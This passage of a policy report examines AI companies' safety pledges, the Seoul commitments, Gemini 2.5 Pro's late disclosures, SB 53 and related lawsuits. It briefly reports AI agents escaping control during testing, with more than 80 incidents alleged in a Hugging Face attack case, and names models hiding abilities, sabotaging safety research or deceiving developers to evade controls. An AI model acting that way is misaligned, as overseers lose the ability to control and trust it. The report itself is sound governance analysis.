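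The Brennan Center credited each company with its best answer and did not check whether any answer was true. Even so, it rated many commitments as only partly met because the answers were vague. X, for instance, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific action. There is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024, but this does not show that the accord worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

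### The promise made in Seoul

The companies went further at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen of them agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

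This is the strongest red line AI companies have jointly set, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Under the text, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it published long explanations, so it can argue that it followed the Seoul procedure. A critic could answer that the clause lets a company change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but doesn't let it drop the obligation to do so.

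The signatories' promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough is untested, because none of them has publicly said it had such a model. OpenAI came closest when its model Astra reached the top level of OpenAI's framework, but the company then judged the safeguards sufficient.

The promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not done so by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. That is consistent with METR's count of 12 companies with frameworks that December. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. All eight breached the promise, and unlike most breaches in the earlier cases, this can be established without a leaked contract or anonymous source. It still received much less attention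 than a document that Google published late.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without the safety report that usually accompanies a launch.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
| 16 April | Published a short model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Published 17 pages with specific test results, mentioning outside testers without naming them |
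| Late June | Published a longer technical report |
| 29 August | Named some of the outside testers, in answer to an open letter |

The first complaint concerned the White House promises. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) argued in April that the promise to report on new models beyond the state of the art almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly have claimed that the promise did not apply.

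On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments too. Their *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group PauseAI UK organised, called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked Google to treat any model the public can use as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say who outside the company tested each model and when.

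Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. According to TIME, a spokesperson said its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. The other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google also said it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after releasing it.

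The institute's access had been disputed before. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

The strength of the case against Google depends on which part of the Seoul text one applies. The text requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and nobody has shown otherwise. The text asks companies to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", so Google did not breach it by giving the British institute the model late. Google's 34-day delay in publishing detailed results was poor practice, particularly for a model it had already offered to hundreds of millions of free users,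 but it is hard to call the delay a breach because the text sets no deadline for publication.

Google's silence about its testers is harder to defend. The last of the eight Seoul paragraphs requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google mentioned outside testers in April but would not tell journalists until August whether the British institute was among them. The text allows secrecy where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and naming a government institute would do neither. Google apparently breached this part of the promise for about five months, then kept it.

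Like Google, OpenAI had gaps in its safety reporting. It released its Deep Research tool 22 days before the tool's safety report and published no report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model, according to TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

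### xAI's late framework

xAI met the deadline of February 2025 only with a draft. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, pointed out that the draft covered future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and did not explain how xAI would choose its safeguards. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date in May and published the framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

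xAI released Grok 4 in July, and TIME reported at the end of August that the company had still not published a safety report for it. This was a more serious lapse than Google's, because Google had a finished framework when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published detailed results about a month later.

The outcome for xAI's framework promise is "breached", then met late, at least in form, though it may still be unmet in substance. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July 2026 that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The Seoul text requires "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold.

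### Grades from an advocate

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and is the broadest regular assessment of their conduct. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

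| Company | Overall grade (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
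| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes |

These grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it kept its promises. Anthropic received the best grade for its framework four months after dropping the framework's central promise. Z.ai scored above zero without publishing a framework, partly because the reviewers considered Chinese regulation.

The same difference affects the index's criticism of military work. The reviewers criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision. He was right about the wording, since Anthropic had ruled out only weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The reviewers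 object that a promise this narrow leaves out a great deal of harm.

The reviewers thought the four highest-graded companies had all "weakened or voided" their promises to pause, which is the finding most relevant to red lines. They called this moving the goalposts, and some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. But the changes differed, since Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause while OpenAI kept a duty to halt at its top risk level. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and wrote that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". No company's framework explicitly permits that, and OpenAI's still requires adequate safeguards before release.

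Google DeepMind's framework received a C. The reviewers welcomed its new coverage of models that manipulate people, models that pursue unintended goals, and models that only Google's staff use, but they could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement. They asked Google to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing.

The institute advocates for AI regulation as well as assessing companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, called legally binding standards "the only solution" in the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, a year before the 2026 index. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call, which the institute itself organised, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another is whether the company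 answered the institute's survey. Axios noted that several panel members share the institute's concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that publish their weights and leave customers to add safeguards.

This background is a reason to treat the overall grades as informed opinion. It matters less for specific findings that anyone can check, such as Z.ai's lack of a framework. The institute acknowledges a limit unrelated to its politics, which is that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

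### A precedent from the chemical industry

The best way to find out whether a promise works is to compare companies that made it with similar companies that did not, but none of these assessments does this. Andrew King and Michael Lenox made such a comparison for the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

The chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt its principles and codes of practice on safety and pollution, but the association did not punish those that fell short. King and Lenox could measure the results because federal law required factories to report their annual releases of each listed toxic chemical. They compared members' factories with those of other chemical companies between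 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size, line of business and the toxicity of what each factory released.

Members' factories improved more slowly than non-members' factories. King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, companies could gain a good reputation from joining the programme while doing little to earn it. This does not mean that members' pollution rose, and the programme may have encouraged non-members to improve too. But the finding counts strongly against assuming that companies that sign a joint promise will behave better than those that don't.

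The White House and Seoul commitments have the weakness King and Lenox identified, since neither contains a penalty. Their result is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a yearly measure of the danger from frontier models comparable to tonnes of toxic chemicals, and there are too few companies for a proper comparison. Mistral and xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, scored lower in the Future of Life Institute's index than Alibaba, which did not sign. That is consistent with King and Lenox's finding, but two non-signatories, both Chinese and subject to different laws, cannot establish a pattern.

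People also watch AI companies more closely than they watch chemical companies. Few people could name the owner of a particular chemical plant, while a missing report on a Google model made the news within weeks. Publicity worked on Google, which named its testers when the parliamentarians complained. It has had less effect on Z.ai, which still had no published framework in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline.

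## Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for doing so under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly known as SB 53. The law requires each company to publish its own rules and follow them, but it doesn't set a general level of safety that models must reach.

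### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights, and dangers from models used only inside the company. The law leaves the choice of approach to the company. For example, it sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

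The rules cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

A company may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. This deadline fills a gap in the White House and Seoul promises, which set none for such reports. If SB 53 had applied in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded the law's computing threshold, Google would probably have had to publish a summary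 on the day of release, even though it called the model "experimental".

The penalty for breaking these rules is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. The California Legislature did not specify how to count violations, so a company might be fined many times for one long breach. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law gives the attorney general no specific power to stop a release.

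SB 53 also makes breaches easier to discover. If employees who work on serious safety risks report a violation to the attorney general, developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

### How a company can weaken its framework legally

Suppose the invented company Northgate promises in its framework not to release any model that crosses a hacking threshold until an outside laboratory has tried to break the model's safeguards. On 10 March a new model crosses the threshold. On 12 March Northgate changes the rule to let its own staff do the check, and on 20 March it releases the model.

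Northgate has until 11 April to publish the new text and a justification. SB 53 sets no standard for how good the justification must be, so Northgate could write that outside testing was too slow. If it publishes in time and its staff did the check, it has complied with the law. If it had released the model on 11 March, before changing the rule, it would have broken its framework and risked a fine. It would also break the law if it told customers that an outside laboratory had done the check.

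SB 53 therefore penalizes companies for lying or for breaching their frameworks, but not for revising them. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published the new policy and its reasons for the change.

It is also unclear which documents are binding. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document. If only the compliance documents count, a company could break its better-known policy without breaking the law. However, SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court could decide that both kinds of document qualify.

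The law does not cover most of the red lines in the earlier cases, such as promises about profits, nonprofit control or publishing weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It therefore does little to enforce limits on how the Pentagon uses a model.

Even serious accidents can fall outside SB 53's reporting rules. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other case is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face triggered none of the disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI,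 which once opposed the law, asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The law already requires frameworks to address risks from internal use, so the main gap is in reporting actual incidents.

Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, ordered California agencies in September to develop further safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state has also passed laws setting standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

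### New York and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

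| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for general-purpose models |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
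| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The EU's AI Act sets duties for everyone who supplies general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable models. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to show developers how they could comply. A company that refuses to sign the Code must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

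OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The safety chapter contains a promise much like the one Anthropic dropped in California. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must give the Commission's AI Office its framework and any updates, so the office can question weak criteria.

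The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the rules, demand documents, evaluate models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers go well beyond California's, but their effect depends on how willing the Commission is to use them against American companies.

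### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, much of this in the United States. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. The main objection is that Congress might remove the state rules without replacing them.

Congress has rejected pre-emption of state AI laws at least twice. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year, supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter opposing this from a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general. The bill passed without pre-emption.

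President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order matters only if those challenges succeed or Congress acts. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that by mid-November 2026 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one.

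### The first complaint under SB 53

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

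OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement to conclude that the model lacked it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate, did not find the wording ambiguous.

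SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This could protect OpenAI if it wrongly said it had complied, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework. On the second point, OpenAI's defence depends on whether its reading of the framework is correct. A clarification in one model's safety report is a poor substitute for amending the framework, because it leaves the disputed text in place for the next model.

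The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the model is known. The outcome remains disputed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but not simply to enforce SB 53. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and an older law on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the community. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, also quotes the state describing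 its case as one about consumer protection and public nuisance.

These laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents.

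OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. The court has not ruled on the allegations. Without details of the 80 incidents, outsiders can't judge how serious most of them were.

For red lines, the most important part of the case is the claim that OpenAI misled people. Consumer law can apply to statements in blog posts as well as in formal frameworks. It works well against false descriptions of current practice, such as "we monitor every test", which are hard to treat as promises. It is less useful against a company that meant to keep a promise but dropped it years later, because the original statement may not have been misleading.

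Other states may bring similar claims. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws.

Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalty, but four of them sued five developers on 12 November under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, the successor to xAI. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be hard for groups mainly concerned about a future catastrophe.

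### What listed companies tell investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added another legal pressure. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over materially false or misleading claims in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Securities fraud laws also cover later statements, but investors then have to show intent or recklessness. OpenAI will face the same rules if it goes public as planned.

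Companies can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let a suit on this ground proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of privacy risks in general terms after discovering an actual flaw. This gives a company good reason to update a filing promptly when it reaches a danger threshold, as Anthropic did shortly before its shares began trading.

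Vague promises are much harder to enforce this way. In 2017 the same court rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which the chief executive had violated, because it considered the code aspirational. A court would probably treat "We put safety first" the same way, but it could check a factual claim such as "We have never released a model before an outside test."

Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. If a company skips a promised test, releases its model early and earns more as a result, its shareholders lose nothing unless the truth comes out and the share price falls. A company that tells investors it has abandoned a red line has not misled them.

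### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Antitrust law, however, may discourage companies from making promises together. AP reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

The suit is weakest in its claim that the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, that plaintiffs need more than evidence that competitors behaved alike. Several chief executives could favour a slowdown because each has seen the same dangers. The subscribers need facts suggesting that the companies made a deal, such as private talks in which they exchanged promises.

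If AI companies agreed to delay better models, the agreement might violate antitrust law even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent unsafe buildings. The court held that antitrust law does not let competitors justify such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A shared testing standard that leaves companies free to compete would be easier to defend.

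Anthropic's Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until there is a ruling or such guidance, companies take the least legal risk by making promises alone, but competition makes those promises the hardest to keep.

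### Proposals for binding limits

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for the AI industry. He wanted the United States to lead it and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

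Such a body would give companies an outside judge. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objects that testing changes little unless companies must also fix the problems testers find. Stockbrokers obey their regulator because it can fine or expel them, and federal law backs those penalties. An AI body that companies joined voluntarily could lose its authority as soon as a member refused to delay a profitable model.

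Another gap in SB 53 is that a company may choose a weak framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would address this. *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, provides for licensed outside organisations to assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. Rubio-Licht reports that the bill, which OpenAI supports, would also place outside evaluators inside companies. Keeping the assessors independent would be difficult. If developers could choose and pay them, a strict assessor would risk losing business to a lenient one.

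Amodei's outline for federal legislation goes further, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The last two would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, because a legal limit would hold back its American competitors too.

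A speed limit requires a way to measure speed, though, which Anthropic has already struggled to define for its own policy. A limit on American companies would also not bind Chinese ones, and the Trump administration has rejected the industry's view of the danger. Even if a law passed, it might do too little, since Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waiting period to delay the full automation of AI research only briefly.

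OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits is meant to relieve the same competitive pressure. If all companies had to stop at the same point, none could cite a careless rival as a reason to lower its safeguards. But the limits are still undefined, and companies that agreed on them privately might face an antitrust claim like the one the chatbot subscribers have brought. Legislators could remove that risk by setting the limits in law, but they would then have to decide how much danger is acceptable, which SB 53 leaves to the companies.
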